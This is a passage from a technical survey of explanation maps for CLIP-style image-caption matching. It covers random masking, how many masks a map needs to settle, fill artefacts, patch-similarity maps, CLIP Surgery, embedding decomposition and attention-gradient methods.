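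The photograph with both a dog and cars is a harder test, because a method that only finds prominent objects would give the same map for any caption. With the caption "a dog", the main features of the map were the dog and the two partly hidden cars. A negative patch, meaning an area that pushes the image away from the caption, also appeared on one of the wheels, but it became stable only with several times the default number of masks. A negative patch there is what one would hope to see if the map depends on the caption.

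This evidence comes from a few photographs that Meijer and Bos selected and inspected by eye. It shows that the method can produce sensible maps for captions, but not how often it does so. Agreement with a person's expectations is also weak evidence about what the model relied on.

### How much of the image to leave visible

For the bee image, the maps were clearest when about 40 to 60 per cent of the image was visible. As the visible fraction moved towards either extreme, the maps' values shrank and strong patches appeared in irrelevant parts of the picture. If this held for every image, showing half of the image would be a safe default.

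The results differed for a photograph of a car with the caption "a bicycle". With 1 to 10 per cent of the image visible, the map marked the car's wheels, mostly their lower parts. At 20 per cent, it marked both the wheels and the car body, but neither clearly. From 30 per cent, it marked the car body and no longer the wheels.

On an 8 × 8 grid, 5 per cent is about three cells. Meijer and Bos suggest as an explanation that when three cells show a wheel and everything else is black, the wheel could well belong to a bicycle. They also suggest that the fenders count against a bicycle, which would explain why the upper parts of the wheels are weaker. When half the picture is visible, it is usually recognisable as a car whether or not the wheels show. The body may then stand out because a recognisable vehicle is nearer to "a bicycle" than an unrecognisable scene is, but this is a guess.

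The same thing happens in the arithmetic. With independent cells, a region's average effect is the effect of revealing it when every other region is visible with probability $p$. For the dog and the lawn that gives

$$\text{dog} = 0.05\,p + 0.12\,(1-p), \qquad \text{grass} = 0.07\,(1-p)$$

where $p$ multiplies a region's effect with the other region visible (zero for the grass) and $1-p$ its effect with the other hidden. At $p=0.1$ the dog gets 0.113 and the grass 0.063. At $p=0.9$ they get 0.057 and 0.007, so the dog's lead grows from less than twofold to eightfold with the model, picture and caption unchanged. Neither map is an error. The first describes what makes a mostly hidden picture match the caption, and the second describes what the match loses when a region disappears from a mostly complete picture. A region whose effect does not depend on the others would get the same value in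 both.

Anyone presenting a map should therefore state its visible fraction, and Meijer and Bos recommend trying several. Very low fractions also leave many masks with nothing visible. At 1 per cent, this happens in about half of all 8 × 8 grids. Sakowicz (2022), in *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods*, pointed out that such masks carry no information about where anything is, and built a version of RISE that avoids them. In a test of that version on ResNet50, the visible fraction affected map quality more, on average, than the grid, the blur or the number of different mask patterns. The test used only two images, though, and most of the difference came from one measure on the image with several objects.

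### Masked images are unlike anything in training

A photograph covered in soft black blotches is unlike almost all the images an encoder is trained on, so a change in the distance may come from the blotches rather than from the loss of what they cover. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval piece of a picture on a plain background, which a classifier may mistake for a balloon. Meijer and Bos kept RISE's constant fill and name this as a weakness of their method.

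The most direct evidence about CLIP comes from research on segmentation, in which one program outlines objects and CLIP names them. In *Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation with Mask-adapted CLIP* (2022), Liang, Wu and colleagues gave CLIP perfect outlines and blanked out everything outside them. It scored 20.1 out of 100 on a measure of overlap between predicted and true areas, while ordinary outlines combined with perfect naming scored 66.5. CLIP's naming was clearly the weak step, but this comparison does not isolate the effect of the blank areas, and leaving the background in place made the results worse. Replacing the blank patches with learned vectors helped considerably, even with CLIP's weights unchanged, which is better evidence that the blank areas were part of the problem. According to *Open-Vocabulary Segmentation with Semantic-Assisted Calibration* (2023), the shape of the hidden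 area also interferes with CLIP's predictions.

Medical classifiers have the same problem. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that a model correctly labels "tumor". When they black out irrelevant areas, the label changes to "healthy" even though the tumour is still visible. They found that this bias tends to get worse as more of the image is hidden.

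The part of the bias that depends only on how many cells a mask hides does little harm to a map, because it gives every cell the same extra credit. The regions keep their order, although one that slightly lowers the match could come out positive. The serious errors come from artefacts that depend on which cells are hidden, as with the balloon.

The simplest remedy is a gentler fill, such as a blur. In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) choose among seven fills for each image, including blur, white, the mean colour and noise. They subtract the masked image's SigLIP embedding from the original's and pick the fill that brings this difference closest in direction to the embedding of the hidden concept's text. This is reasonable in their work, where SigLIP is only a tool for explaining another model. If the goal were to explain SigLIP's own match score, the rule could exaggerate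 the region's importance, because it would favour fills that remove the caption's content most cleanly from the embedding.

Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, argue that blur and noise also produce unnatural images, so they fill the hidden region with plausible content from a generative model. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, added infilling to three existing methods. The altered images became more plausible, the maps did better on three measures of accuracy, and the results depended less on the settings. Both papers are about classifiers. Infilling also changes what the map measures. If a car's wheels are hidden, the generator will probably paint new ones, and the map will then assign little importance to the original wheels.

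A Vision Transformer can process a subset of its patches, so another option is to leave patches out, which requires no fill. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) describes Transformer Input Sampling, a method related to RISE that leaves out tokens instead of painting over pixels. However, an image with half its patches missing is still unusual for the encoder.

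Sridhar and colleagues correct a classifier's outputs rather than changing the images. They fit a linear formula that makes its predictions on masked images agree with its predictions on whole ones. This takes little compute and works well in their medical tests. With a single caption, however, there is only one output to correct, and a linear formula with a positive slope would not change the ranking of the masks, so the Distance Explainer map would stay the same. The correction could help only if it varied with the amount hidden, which is what they recommend for classifiers.

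The remaining option is to hide less. FIxLIP, a method by Baniecki and colleagues that masks words as well as patches, has a setting for the fraction left visible, because heavily masked pictures become unrecognisable and heavily masked captions become ambiguous. They compared values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 on 1,000 image-caption pairs. Setting it to 0.7 gave rankings that were more faithful to CLIP's score when up to half of the input was missing, but 0.3 did better when more than half was missing. For the picture of the car and the caption "a bicycle", hiding less would give the encoder more natural pictures and produce a map that leaves out the wheels.

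## Why caption maps need more masks to settle

Running a random-mask method twice on the same image and caption gives two slightly different maps. The difference is sampling noise, and a map has settled once this noise is small compared with the pattern that stays the same between runs. Meijer and Bos report that maps need more masks to settle when an image is compared with a caption than with a second image. They offer little evidence for this, but a short calculation shows how it could be true and rules out one tempting explanation.

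### What the experiments report

In one sentence of a discussion of grid sizes, Meijer and Bos write that captions need "even more masks" to reach the same noise reduction as image references, but they don't give a number. They link this to their impression that the caption maps looked slightly less sharp, which they suggest might be due to the model or to poorly chosen settings. The model is a serious possibility, since only the captions went through CLIP.

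The mask counts in Lin and colleagues' work on COCOA are also consistent with captions needing more masks, but the comparison has a similar problem. Lin and colleagues used 5,000 masks for image references on three models other than CLIP, and 20,000 for captions on CLIP, and give no reason for the increase. They also used 20,000 for the CLIP maps in which an image was its own reference, so the higher count came with the change of model and not specifically with captions.

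For image pairs, Meijer and Bos made maps with different random seeds and measured how much each pixel's value varied between them. The table shows their measurements for the bee and the fly, with two calculated columns for comparison.

| Masks | Measured variation between seeds | Square-root rule, starting from 0.139 | Expected from random masks alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.139 | 0.139 | 0.149 |
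| 500 | 0.064 | 0.062 | 0.067 |
| 2,000 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.033 |

The variation falls as one over the square root of the number of masks, as it does for most averages of random samples, so halving it takes four times as many masks. At the default of 1,000 masks, the rule gives a variation of about 0.044.

The last column is the variation one would get by choosing the "closest" and "farthest" masks without measuring any distances. The calculation assumes that each map is a difference between two averages, and it allows for the masks' soft edges. The measured values are only slightly lower, so nearly all the variation between seeds comes from which masks were drawn. The other two image pairs support this. Meijer and Bos compared a flower with a car, and a photograph of a dog and cars with a car, and got values within 0.002 of those for the bee and the fly.

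A caption would therefore probably give about the same numbers. If caption maps look noisier, they probably have a weaker pattern with the same amount of noise. This measure of variation can't detect a weaker pattern because it doesn't compare the noise with the pattern.

### Signal and noise under ranking

The strength of the pattern depends on how closely the score follows each region. Let $r$ be the correlation, across random masks, between a region's visibility and the match score. When each region is visible half the time,

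$$r = \frac{\Delta}{2\sigma}$$

where $\Delta$ is the average rise in the score from showing the region and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the score across masks. In the invented example of a dog on a lawn, $\sigma$ is 0.049. Showing the dog raises the score by 0.085 on average, so its $r$ is 0.86, and the grass, with a rise of 0.035, has an $r$ of 0.36.

The square of $r$ is the share of the score's variation that the region accounts for by itself. The dog accounts for 75 per cent and the grass for 13 per cent. The rest arises because each region partly makes up for the absence of the other. When masks show or hide each cell independently, these shares can't add up to more than one. If all 64 cells of an 8 × 8 grid had equal effects, each could have an $r$ of at most 0.125, so values around 0.1 are not unusual.

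Meijer and Bos's method ranks $N$ masks by distance and keeps the closest and farthest tenths. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, the closest tenth score on average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean. A region is then visible in a fraction $(1+1.755r)/2$ of the closest masks and $(1-1.755r)/2$ of the farthest, so its expected value in the map is $1.755r$.

The noise in each fraction is like the noise in the share of heads from $N/10$ coin tosses. The difference between two such fractions has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{5/N}$. For the signal to be three times the noise,

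$$1.755\,r = 3\sqrt{\frac{5}{N}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad N \approx \frac{14.6}{r^2}$$

| Correlation $r$ | Share of the score's variation | Masks needed, keeping 10 per cent per side | Masks needed, correlating over all masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | 365 | 225 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 1,460 | 900 |
| 0.05 | 0.25% | 5,840 | 3,600 |
| 0.025 | 0.06% | 23,400 | 14,400 |

If a region's correlation with the score is half as strong for a caption as for a second image, the caption's map needs four times as many masks. The default of 1,000 masks is enough for regions with an $r$ of at least 0.12. Soft mask edges do not affect the formula, because they shrink the signal and the noise by the same factor.

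Three times the noise is a modest standard, because about one in six maps with 64 cells would have at least one cell that passes it by chance. If the signal is typically three times the noise across a whole map, two maps made from separate sets of masks have a correlation of about 0.9. Users can therefore check whether a map has settled without knowing $r$, by making two maps with different seeds and adding masks to both until their correlation reaches about 0.9.

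The method in the last column of the table uses every mask and correlates each region's visibility with the score. It needs $9/r^2$ masks, 38 per cent fewer than keeping a tenth per side. Keeping 27 per cent per side would take about $11.1/r^2$, and splitting all the masks into a closer and a farther half about $14.1/r^2$. Halves need nearly as many masks as tenths because the larger groups have less noise but also a weaker signal, and the two effects nearly cancel. This may explain why Meijer and Bos saw no meaningful change when they kept more than 10 per cent.

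### Low scores are not the cause under ranking

How noisy a ranked map is depends on how much of the variation in caption scores comes from the region of interest. Captions typically match an image at only about 0.3, but neither this low level nor the narrow range of the scores can make the map noisier, because the map depends only on how the scores order the masks.

The level does matter for RISE's original formula, which adds up the masks weighted by their raw scores and divides by the expected number of times each pixel is visible. Let $\mu$ be the average score over the masks. A region then stands out from the rest of the map by about $r\sigma$, while its own noise is $\sqrt{(\mu^2+\sigma^2)/N}$. Setting the signal to three times the noise gives

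$$N \approx \frac{9}{r^2}\left(1+\frac{\mu^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The noise is therefore worst when the average weight is large compared with the spread of the weights. Whether maps for captions are noisier than maps for images depends on whether the weights are similarities or distances. The following figures assume that $r$ is 0.1 and $\sigma$ is 0.02, and the averages for the two references are invented.

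| Reference | Average similarity | Masks needed with similarity weights | Masks needed with distance weights | Masks needed with ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption | 0.25 | 142,000 | 1,270,000 | 1,460 |
| Second image | 0.60 | 811,000 | 361,000 | 1,460 |

The caption's low scores are an advantage with similarity weights but a handicap with distance weights, because a low similarity is a large distance. Meijer and Bos started with distance weights, so low caption scores would have added noise to their first version but not to the one they published.

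Subtracting the average score from every weight removes the extra term. Dividing each region's total by the number of masks that showed it has almost the same effect. A foil also helps if its average score is similar to the caption's, because the difference between the two scores then averages near zero. An image used as its own reference has a high average similarity, which could explain some of the scatter that Lin and colleagues saw in such maps even with 20,000 masks.

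### Guarantees on the number of masks

Two papers derive the number of masks from a mathematical guarantee. Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues (2021), in *RELAX*, compare an image's embedding with the embeddings of its own masked copies. They define a pixel's importance as the average of the similarity multiplied by the mask's value at that pixel. If the similarity always lies between 0 and 1, the estimate is within $t$ of the true value with probability at least $1-\delta$ when

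$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2t^2}$$

They used 3,000 masks and state that this keeps the error below 0.01 with 99 per cent probability. By their formula, 3,000 masks only keep the error below about 0.03, and keeping it below 0.01 takes about 26,500. When they measured the errors on ten photographs, using many extra masks to approximate the true values, the errors were much smaller than the bound. They say this is because masking never removes all the information in an image, so similarities near 0 rarely occur. Another reason may be that their software divides by each pixel's actual visibility, which removes much of the noise described above.

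RELAX also produces an uncertainty map, which shows how much the similarity varies from mask to mask. That variation doesn't shrink as masks are added, so it doesn't show whether the importance map has settled. *REPEAT* (Wickstrøm, Brüsch and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to measuring this. It runs RELAX ten times with new masks, marks the pixels that score above the average in each map, and checks how consistently each pixel is marked. REPEAT treats a pixel that is marked every time as certainly important, even if its exact score varies.

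Ten runs of 3,000 masks take a lot of computation, so the REPEAT paper proposes a bound on the number of masks that accounts for the range of similarities. The researchers masked 1,000 photographs 1,000 times each and found similarities between 0.5 and 0.84 with a ResNet18 encoder. They then multiplied the RELAX bound by the width of this range, 0.34. For an error of at most 0.035 with 95 per cent probability, this gives about 510 masks, although the figure in the paper is 1,258.

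The formula also needs correcting. The width should be squared, and the quantity being averaged is the similarity times the mask value. This product is zero whenever the pixel is hidden, so the relevant range is 0 to 0.84, and the corrected bound is about 1,060 masks. The researchers chose roughly 1,000 per run, partly because they wanted some variety between runs. That number is also reasonable under the corrected bound.

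Neither bound explains why captions would need more masks. The RELAX bound is the same for every reference, and the corrected range-based bound would even require fewer masks for captions. If a caption's similarity never exceeded 0.35, about 180 masks would guarantee the same error of 0.035. But that error could be larger than the entire spread of the caption's scores, so the map might show only noise. A bound on absolute error is useful only when one knows how large the regions' effects are.

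### Possible reasons for a weaker correlation

A caption needs more masks under ranking if its regions have a lower $r$. This can happen because the regions affect the score less, or because something else makes the score vary more. There are several plausible hypotheses about the cause.

One possible reason caption maps need more masks is that part of an object may be enough to match a caption. Any recognisable piece of a bee might be enough for "a bee", whereas each piece might add to the match with a particular photograph of a bee, for example by showing its pose or colouring. Suppose an object covers four cells and nothing else affects the score. If each cell adds the same amount, each has an $r$ of 0.5. If any one cell is enough for the full score, the score drops only when all four are hidden, in one mask out of sixteen. Each cell's $r$ is then 0.26, and the map needs nearly four times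 as many masks to settle.

Another possible cause is variation in how much of the picture remains visible. With 64 independent cells, typically 28 to 36 are showing. A fuller picture may match almost any caption better, regardless of which cells it shows. If this effect accounted for half the variation in the score, the number of masks needed would double. Always showing exactly 32 cells would remove most of this variation, whatever the reference. Meijer and Bos suggest choosing masks more carefully so that fewer are needed.

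The modality gap could contribute too, because the part of the score that all captions share also changes with each mask. But CLIP's image embeddings also share a direction, so comparing with a second image instead of a caption has a similar problem, and it isn't clear which comparison is affected more.

Some possible causes are unrelated to captions. Hiding an object can move a classifier's probability from one class to another, which may give the regions of Meijer and Bos's image pairs an unusually high $r$. Their CLIP model also divides a picture into 7 × 7 patches, while their randomly shifted masks have 8 × 8 cells, so a cell usually covers parts of several patches. This could blur the effect of hiding it.

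The opposite result is also plausible, because a short caption may depend on one object in a few cells, while a second image can match many parts of the picture. The caption's variation would then be concentrated in fewer cells, each with a higher $r$. The difference between the two references could easily vary between captions.

### A test with one encoder

A controlled test would use the same CLIP model and the same masked images to compare a photograph with a caption and with a second image. A researcher would encode, say, 10,000 masked copies of the photograph. This step takes the most computation but is only done once, because the embeddings can be stored in about 20 megabytes if each has 512 entries. Comparing them all with the caption then takes one run of the text encoder and 10,000 dot products. Comparing them with the second image takes one run of the image encoder and another 10,000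 dot products.

From the stored embeddings, the researcher can compute each region's $r$ for both references and count how many masks it takes for two separate maps to agree. Both references use the same masked images, so any mask artefacts are the same for both. If the caption's correlations are no weaker, the difference Meijer and Bos saw probably came from their models. If they are weaker, the same embeddings can help find the cause. Subtracting the average score of many captions would test the effect of the modality gap, and comparing only masks that show the same number of cells would test the effect of how much of the image is visible.

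A single photograph is an ambiguous reference, so the test would be better with several captions and several photographs of the same subject, repeated on a few hundred explained images. Lin and colleagues' CLIP experiment had most of the necessary setup, since it made maps for both captions and photographs using one encoder and equal numbers of masks. They compared what the maps highlighted, whereas this test would compare how quickly the maps settle.

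### Finer grids and maps that do not settle

Smaller cells give more detailed maps but need more masks. Splitting every cell into four divides its effect among four smaller cells. If the effects simply add up, each $r$ falls by half and the number of masks rises fourfold. When all the cells share the variation equally, the formula gives about 14.6 masks per cell:

| Grid | Cells | Masks needed |
|---|---|---|
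| 8 × 8 | 64 | 930 |
| 16 × 16 | 256 | 3,700 |
| 32 × 32 | 1,024 | 15,000 |

This fits what Meijer and Bos saw. Grids of 2 × 2 and 4 × 4 were too coarse, while grids between 8 × 8 and 16 × 16 outlined parts such as a bee's wings more precisely. Grids finer than 32 × 32 were too noisy unless the researchers added more masks.

Class labels can also require many masks. In *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021) ran RISE three times on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with 32,768 masks per run. They used a ResNet-50 classifier and a 7 × 7 grid with half the cells visible. The three maps agreed closely enough to count as settled for only 389 photographs. In one example that did settle, a bull mastiff, some of the maps still differed too much at 8,000 masks, the number RISE's inventors used for this classifier.

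The figure of 389 depends on a somewhat arbitrary limit. Brunke and colleagues set it at the most common distance between maps in their sample and checked by eye that it gave good results. Such a limit will exclude many photographs. Still, their result shows that slow convergence isn't unique to captions and that a few thousand masks are not always enough.

Changing how much of the image each mask shows can help. The maps for a photograph of a goldfish never came close to agreeing with half the image visible. They agreed with a tenth visible, but only near the full 32,768 masks. This may be because the classifier recognised the goldfish under nearly every mask that showed half the picture. Its scores would then have had a high average and a small spread, which is the worst case for RISE's raw weights. If so, subtracting the average score might have helped without changing what the map measures.

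A finer grid did not always make the maps differ more between runs in these experiments. From 3 × 3 to 7 × 7, the distance between runs rose for a photograph of a Yorkshire terrier but fell for one of pugs. A cell that fits an object well can have a stronger effect than a larger cell that mixes the object with its background, so the fourfold rule is only a rough guide.

### Using fewer or better-chosen masks

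If the number of masks grows with the number of regions, an obvious remedy is to use fewer regions. *Concept Regions Matter*, by Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, presents a method called CCI that groups CLIP's patches by the similarity of their embeddings, so that each group tends to cover one object or one kind of background. The paper's illustration has seven groups. CCI blocks attention to each group's patches in turn, in every layer of the encoder, and records how far the match score falls. This takes one run per group plus one for the whole image, and it requires no fill colour.

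CCI draws no random masks, so it has none of the noise described above, although its grouping step can vary with the starting point. Agarwal and colleagues tested the maps by replacing the highest-ranked pixels with noise and measuring how quickly CLIP's accuracy fell. When CLIP searched for COCO images by caption, the area under the top-5 accuracy curve (lower is better) was 0.106 with CCI and 0.267 with Grad-ECLIP, the next best method. Their main results don't include RISE, so they don't show how CCI compares with random masking.

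CCI gains speed by hiding patches in groups, but every patch in a group gets the same value, so the map can't separate a dog's head from its body if both are in one group. And because CCI hides one group at a time, it can miss a group, like the grass in the earlier example, when another group makes up for its absence. With seven groups, a simple solution is to run all $2^7 = 128$ combinations, which is about an eighth of Meijer and Bos's default number of masks. This would give exact averages for these groups, including the effects of groups that substitute for one another.

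Ordered region search keeps the small regions but chooses each mask based on earlier results. A greedy search starts from an empty picture, tries adding each region, keeps the one that raises the score most, and repeats until it has ranked them all. It gives the same order every time, but the number of runs grows with the square of the number of regions. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report about 4,080 runs for 64 regions in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*. PhaseWin, a faster variant, took 1,500 to 1,900 runs in their tests on two image models. Under ranking, 4,080 random masks would be enough for regions with an $r$ of about 0.06, so greedy search saves runs only when the correlations are weaker than that.

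Gu and colleagues improve the search by finding a good starting set of regions. In one version, they test larger groups and pairs of groups before single regions. On a CLIP model, this reduced the greedy search to about 3,390 runs, and the score recovered faster as regions were added. Another version, TRACE, samples masks showing a fixed number of regions and favours the regions that appear in the highest-scoring masks. Because TRACE samples at random, its results still vary a little each time it is used.

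These searches explain the probability of a class or of a model's answer, but they could also be used with a caption's match score. They rank regions instead of giving each one a value, and they look for whatever raises the score most. With CLIP, they could find combinations of fragments that match the caption better than the whole photograph does. Such a result would be repeatable, but it might explain little about why the original image matched.

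## Maps read from patch features, attention and gradients

A single run of the image encoder produces a vector for every patch and attention weights in every layer, and one backward pass gives the gradient of the match score with respect to any of them. Several methods build a map from these intermediate results. They are faster than methods that hide regions, which often need hundreds or thousands of runs, and most have no sampling noise because they draw no random masks. But a map explains the match score only if the score depends on the quantities the map is made from.

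### Comparing each patch with the caption

The simplest of these maps compares every patch directly with the caption. Software passes the final layer's patch vectors through the projection that turns the class token into the image embedding, and scales them to length one. If $p_i$ is the result for patch $i$ and $v(t)$ is the caption's embedding, also of length one, the patch's value is

$$m_i = p_i\cdot v(t)$$

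An image-text similarity map requires one run of each encoder and gives one value per patch, which software usually rescales to between 0 and 1. The caption is used only in the final dot product, so one run of the image encoder is enough to make maps for any number of captions.

In CLIP, background patches tend to score higher for "a dog" than the patches that show the dog, as Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found in *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*. They subtracted the average score outside the outlined object from the average score inside it, on a scale from −100 to 100. The difference was negative for all five versions of CLIP they tried, on all four datasets, and ranged from −9.9 to −27.9. The table shows the results for a version with a 14 × 14 grid of patches, alongside those for their repair, CLIP Surgery.

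| Dataset | Similarity map | CLIP Surgery |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-S50 | −18.8 | 36.5 |
| VOC 2012 | −19.9 | 41.6 |
| PASCAL Context | −16.7 | 34.3 |
| COCO 2017 | −23.4 | 35.4 |

If the map is reliably reversed, one could invert it. Yu, Yu and Wang (2024) do this in *Attention Prompting on Image for Large Vision-Language Models*, where they use CLIP to highlight parts of a picture for a second model. They too found that blank or single-coloured areas score higher than objects, including objects that the text does not mention. The inverted map therefore marks everything with visible content and can't separate a dog from the car next to it, even if the text mentions only the dog.

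The two teams explain the high background scores differently. Li and colleagues attribute them to attention in the last layer. In an attention layer, each patch has a query, a key and a value, all computed from its vector. The layer compares a patch's query with every patch's key, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and outputs the weighted average of the values. They found that the patch most similar to the label had most of its attention on the background. They argue that CLIP is never trained to identify which patches belong together, so queries and keys can link unrelated regions.

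Yu and colleagues suggest that a blank patch, such as a patch of sky, has little information of its own, so the encoder may use it to store information about the rest of the picture until the class token collects it. The sky would then match the caption because it holds a summary of the image. Both explanations could be right, since Li and colleagues measured attention only in the last layer and the blank patches could have collected their information in earlier layers.

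The similarity maps also have bright spots in irrelevant places. Li and colleagues found much the same spots in a map for an empty string as in the maps for real labels, so the spots have little to do with the label.

### CLIP Surgery

CLIP Surgery repairs the map without any training. It makes three changes:

1. It replaces the comparison of queries with keys by a comparison of values with values. A patch's value vector is most similar to itself and to those of patches with similar content, so each patch mainly exchanges information with its own object.
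2. It runs this new attention on a separate path that starts partway through the encoder, while the original path continues unchanged. The new path omits the feed-forward networks, which are the parts of each layer that transform every patch separately. Li and colleagues had found that the last of these networks produces a vector with a cosine of only 0.12 to the correct labels, lower than the whole model gives to wrong labels.
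3. It subtracts what the labels have in common. With many labels, this is a weighted average over all of them. With a single caption, an empty string takes the place of the other labels.

For a single caption, the third change gives

$$m_i = p_i\cdot\big(v(t)-v(\text{empty})\big)$$

The empty string acts as a foil, applied to each patch instead of to the whole image.

On PASCAL Context, the first two changes raised the difference between object and background from −16.7 to 31.2, and the third raised it to 34.3. Changing the attention in only the last layer gave 29.1. Changing it in several layers without the separate path gave −7.7, because each altered layer disturbed the next.

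The repaired map locates objects much better, but the match score still comes from the original path. Zhao and colleagues argue that maps of this kind can highlight features that the final prediction doesn't use. Li and colleagues say that their method explains the original CLIP because it keeps all of CLIP's weights. Their results show that those weights contain enough information to find the object, but the results are weaker evidence about which patches raised a particular match score.

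### Why patch similarity is not an attribution

The unrepaired similarity map has the same problem. CLIP builds its image embedding from the class token alone, so replacing every final patch vector with random numbers would not change the match score. The gradient of the score with respect to those vectors is therefore zero, and training does not push a final patch vector towards the words that describe the patch.

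The last layer's weights aren't suited to patches either. This layer updates the class token using the class token's query and the patches' keys and values. The patches' queries affect only the patches' outputs, which aren't used in the score. Training has therefore fitted the last layer's query weights and feed-forward network to the class token alone, but the similarity map applies them to patches. This may be why Li and colleagues gained so much from changing the attention in that one layer.

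SigLIP's final patch vectors do affect the score, but only after its pooling layer transforms each one with learned weights and scales the result. A patch vector could point away from the caption's embedding and still, once transformed, move the image embedding towards it. So in SigLIP too, a patch vector's cosine with the caption doesn't measure its contribution to the score.

### Splitting the embedding into patch contributions

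A better approach is to follow what each patch adds to the embedding. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) do this in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*. Their method relies on the fact that each layer of a Vision Transformer adds its output to a running total. The final class token is the sum of its starting value, the outputs of the attention layers and the outputs of the feed-forward networks. Each attention output is in turn a weighted sum over patches. The image embedding can therefore be written as

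$$f(x) = \sum_i c_i + r, \qquad c_i = \sum_{l,h} P\,\alpha_i^{l,h}\, W^{l,h} z_i^{l-1}$$

Here $z_i^{l-1}$ is the vector of patch $i$ as it enters layer $l$. Each attention layer has several heads, which are separate sets of attention weights. The class token's attention weight on patch $i$ in head $h$ is $\alpha_i^{l,h}$. The matrix $W^{l,h}$ is that head's learned transformation, and $P$ is the projection into the space shared with captions. The remainder $r$ contains the feed-forward outputs, the class token's starting value and its attention to itself.

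Taking the dot product with the caption's embedding and dividing by the length of $f(x)$ splits the match score in the same way:

$$s(x,t) = \sum_i \frac{c_i\cdot v(t)}{\lVert f(x)\rVert} + \frac{r\cdot v(t)}{\lVert f(x)\rVert}$$

Each patch's term is its value in the map, and it can be negative. The terms and the remainder add up exactly to the score. The encoder's normalisation of its vectors isn't linear, but Gandelsman and colleagues record the mean and spread it used for this image and treat them as constants.

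The method needs one run of the encoder, with the intermediate vectors and attention weights stored. As with the similarity map, the caption is used only at the end. Foils are easy to add, because subtracting the foil's map from the caption's gives exactly the map for the difference between their scores. For their tests on ImageNet, Gandelsman and colleagues subtracted the average map over all the class descriptions, which in effect uses all the descriptions together as the foil.

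The remainder has little effect on classification. Replacing the feed-forward networks' direct contributions with their averages over ImageNet lowered accuracy from 70.2 to 67.0 per cent in the smallest model tested and from 78.0 to 76.3 per cent in the largest. Replacing all but the last four attention layers in the same way also had little effect on accuracy. These parts therefore vary little between images in ways that affect the chosen class, but they could still supply a large, nearly constant part of a single caption's score, which the patch map would leave out.

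The split is arithmetically exact, but it shows only where the class token picked up information, which may not be where the information came from. By the last few layers, a patch's vector also contains information from other patches. If a patch of sky stores information about the dog, as Yu and colleagues suggest, the split may attribute the dog's contribution to the sky. Gandelsman and colleagues acknowledge that they measure only direct effects.

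A patch's contribution also differs from how much the score would drop if the patch were removed. Suppose the class token's attention is split equally between a dog patch and a lawn patch, whose transformed vectors have dot products of 0.4 and 0.1 with the caption. The dog contributes 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 and the lawn 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, for a total of 0.25. If the dog patch is removed, all the attention goes to the lawn and the total falls to 0.10, a drop of 0.15 rather than the 0.20 the dog contributed.

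Gandelsman and colleagues tested their patch maps against object outlines in 4,276 ImageNet pictures. The average overlap was 54.5 per cent, against 47.5 per cent for the best earlier method they compared. To test the decomposition more directly, they found short texts that describe what each head in the last four layers responds to, such as colours, shapes or places. They then removed the contributions of the heads that respond to places and gave the model pictures of birds on misleading backgrounds, such as waterbirds on land. In one model, accuracy on the hardest group of pictures rose from 47.7 to 72.9 per cent, while removing random heads gave 57.7 per cent at best. The decomposition had correctly identified parts of the model that caused errors, but it supports the patch maps only indirectly because the test was of heads.

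### Multiplying attention by its gradient

An older method tries to trace information back through all the layers. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) introduced it in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*. It needs the attention weights $A$ of every layer and the gradient $\nabla A$ of the explanation target with respect to them. For each layer, it multiplies the two entry by entry, sets negative results to zero and averages over the heads:

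$$\bar A = \text{average over heads of } (\nabla A \odot A)^+$$

The gradient brings in information that attention weights lack. Suppose a head in the last layer gives the class token the output $o=\sum_i \alpha_i v_i$, where $v_i$ is the value vector of patch $i$, and let $w$ be the gradient of the match score with respect to $o$. Then

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial \alpha_i} = w\cdot v_i$$

The attention $\alpha_i$ is the class token's weight on the patch, and $w\cdot v_i$ is how much the score would rise per unit of that weight. Their product estimates the patch's contribution through that head. The caption affects the map only through $w$, so without the gradient the map would be the same for every caption.

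To combine the layers, the method starts with the identity matrix $R=I$, in which each patch is relevant only to itself. It then goes through the layers from first to last, replacing $R$ with $R+\bar A R$ at each one. After two layers this gives

$$R = I + \bar A_1 + \bar A_2 + \bar A_2\bar A_1$$

The last term covers indirect routes, in which one patch passes information to a second patch, which passes it to the class token. If the two steps have weights of 0.2 and 0.3, the route adds 0.06 to the first patch's relevance. The map is the class token's row of $R$. The calculation takes one forward and one backward pass.

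Chefer and colleagues tested the method on two models that mix image and text inside one network, and on an object detector. Later researchers applied it to CLIP, and their papers call it HilaCAM, GAME, CheferCAM or Bi-Modal. In the tests by Li and colleagues, it gave objects higher values than the background, but only by 4 to 8 points on the scale from −100 to 100. One reason may be that CLIP's attention is very sparse. If a few patches get nearly all of it, multiplying by attention removes most of the others from the map, whatever their gradients. The method also discards negative values, so the map can't show that a region lowers the match.

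### Grad-ECLIP

Zhao and colleagues' Grad-ECLIP keeps the gradient but weakens the influence of attention. Like the patch decomposition, their derivation starts from the fact that the class token is a sum of the layers' outputs, so the match score is roughly a sum of contributions from each layer. For images, they use only the last layer because adding earlier ones made the maps noisier.

They approximate the last layer's part of the score by a weighted sum of the channels, or entries, of the attention output $o$. To choose the weights, they require this sum to have the same gradient as the real score, which gives

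$$w_c = \frac{\partial s(x,t)}{\partial o_c}$$

A channel gets a large positive weight if increasing it would move the image embedding towards the caption. This is the only place where the caption enters. Since $o$ is the attention-weighted sum of the value vectors, the score is approximately

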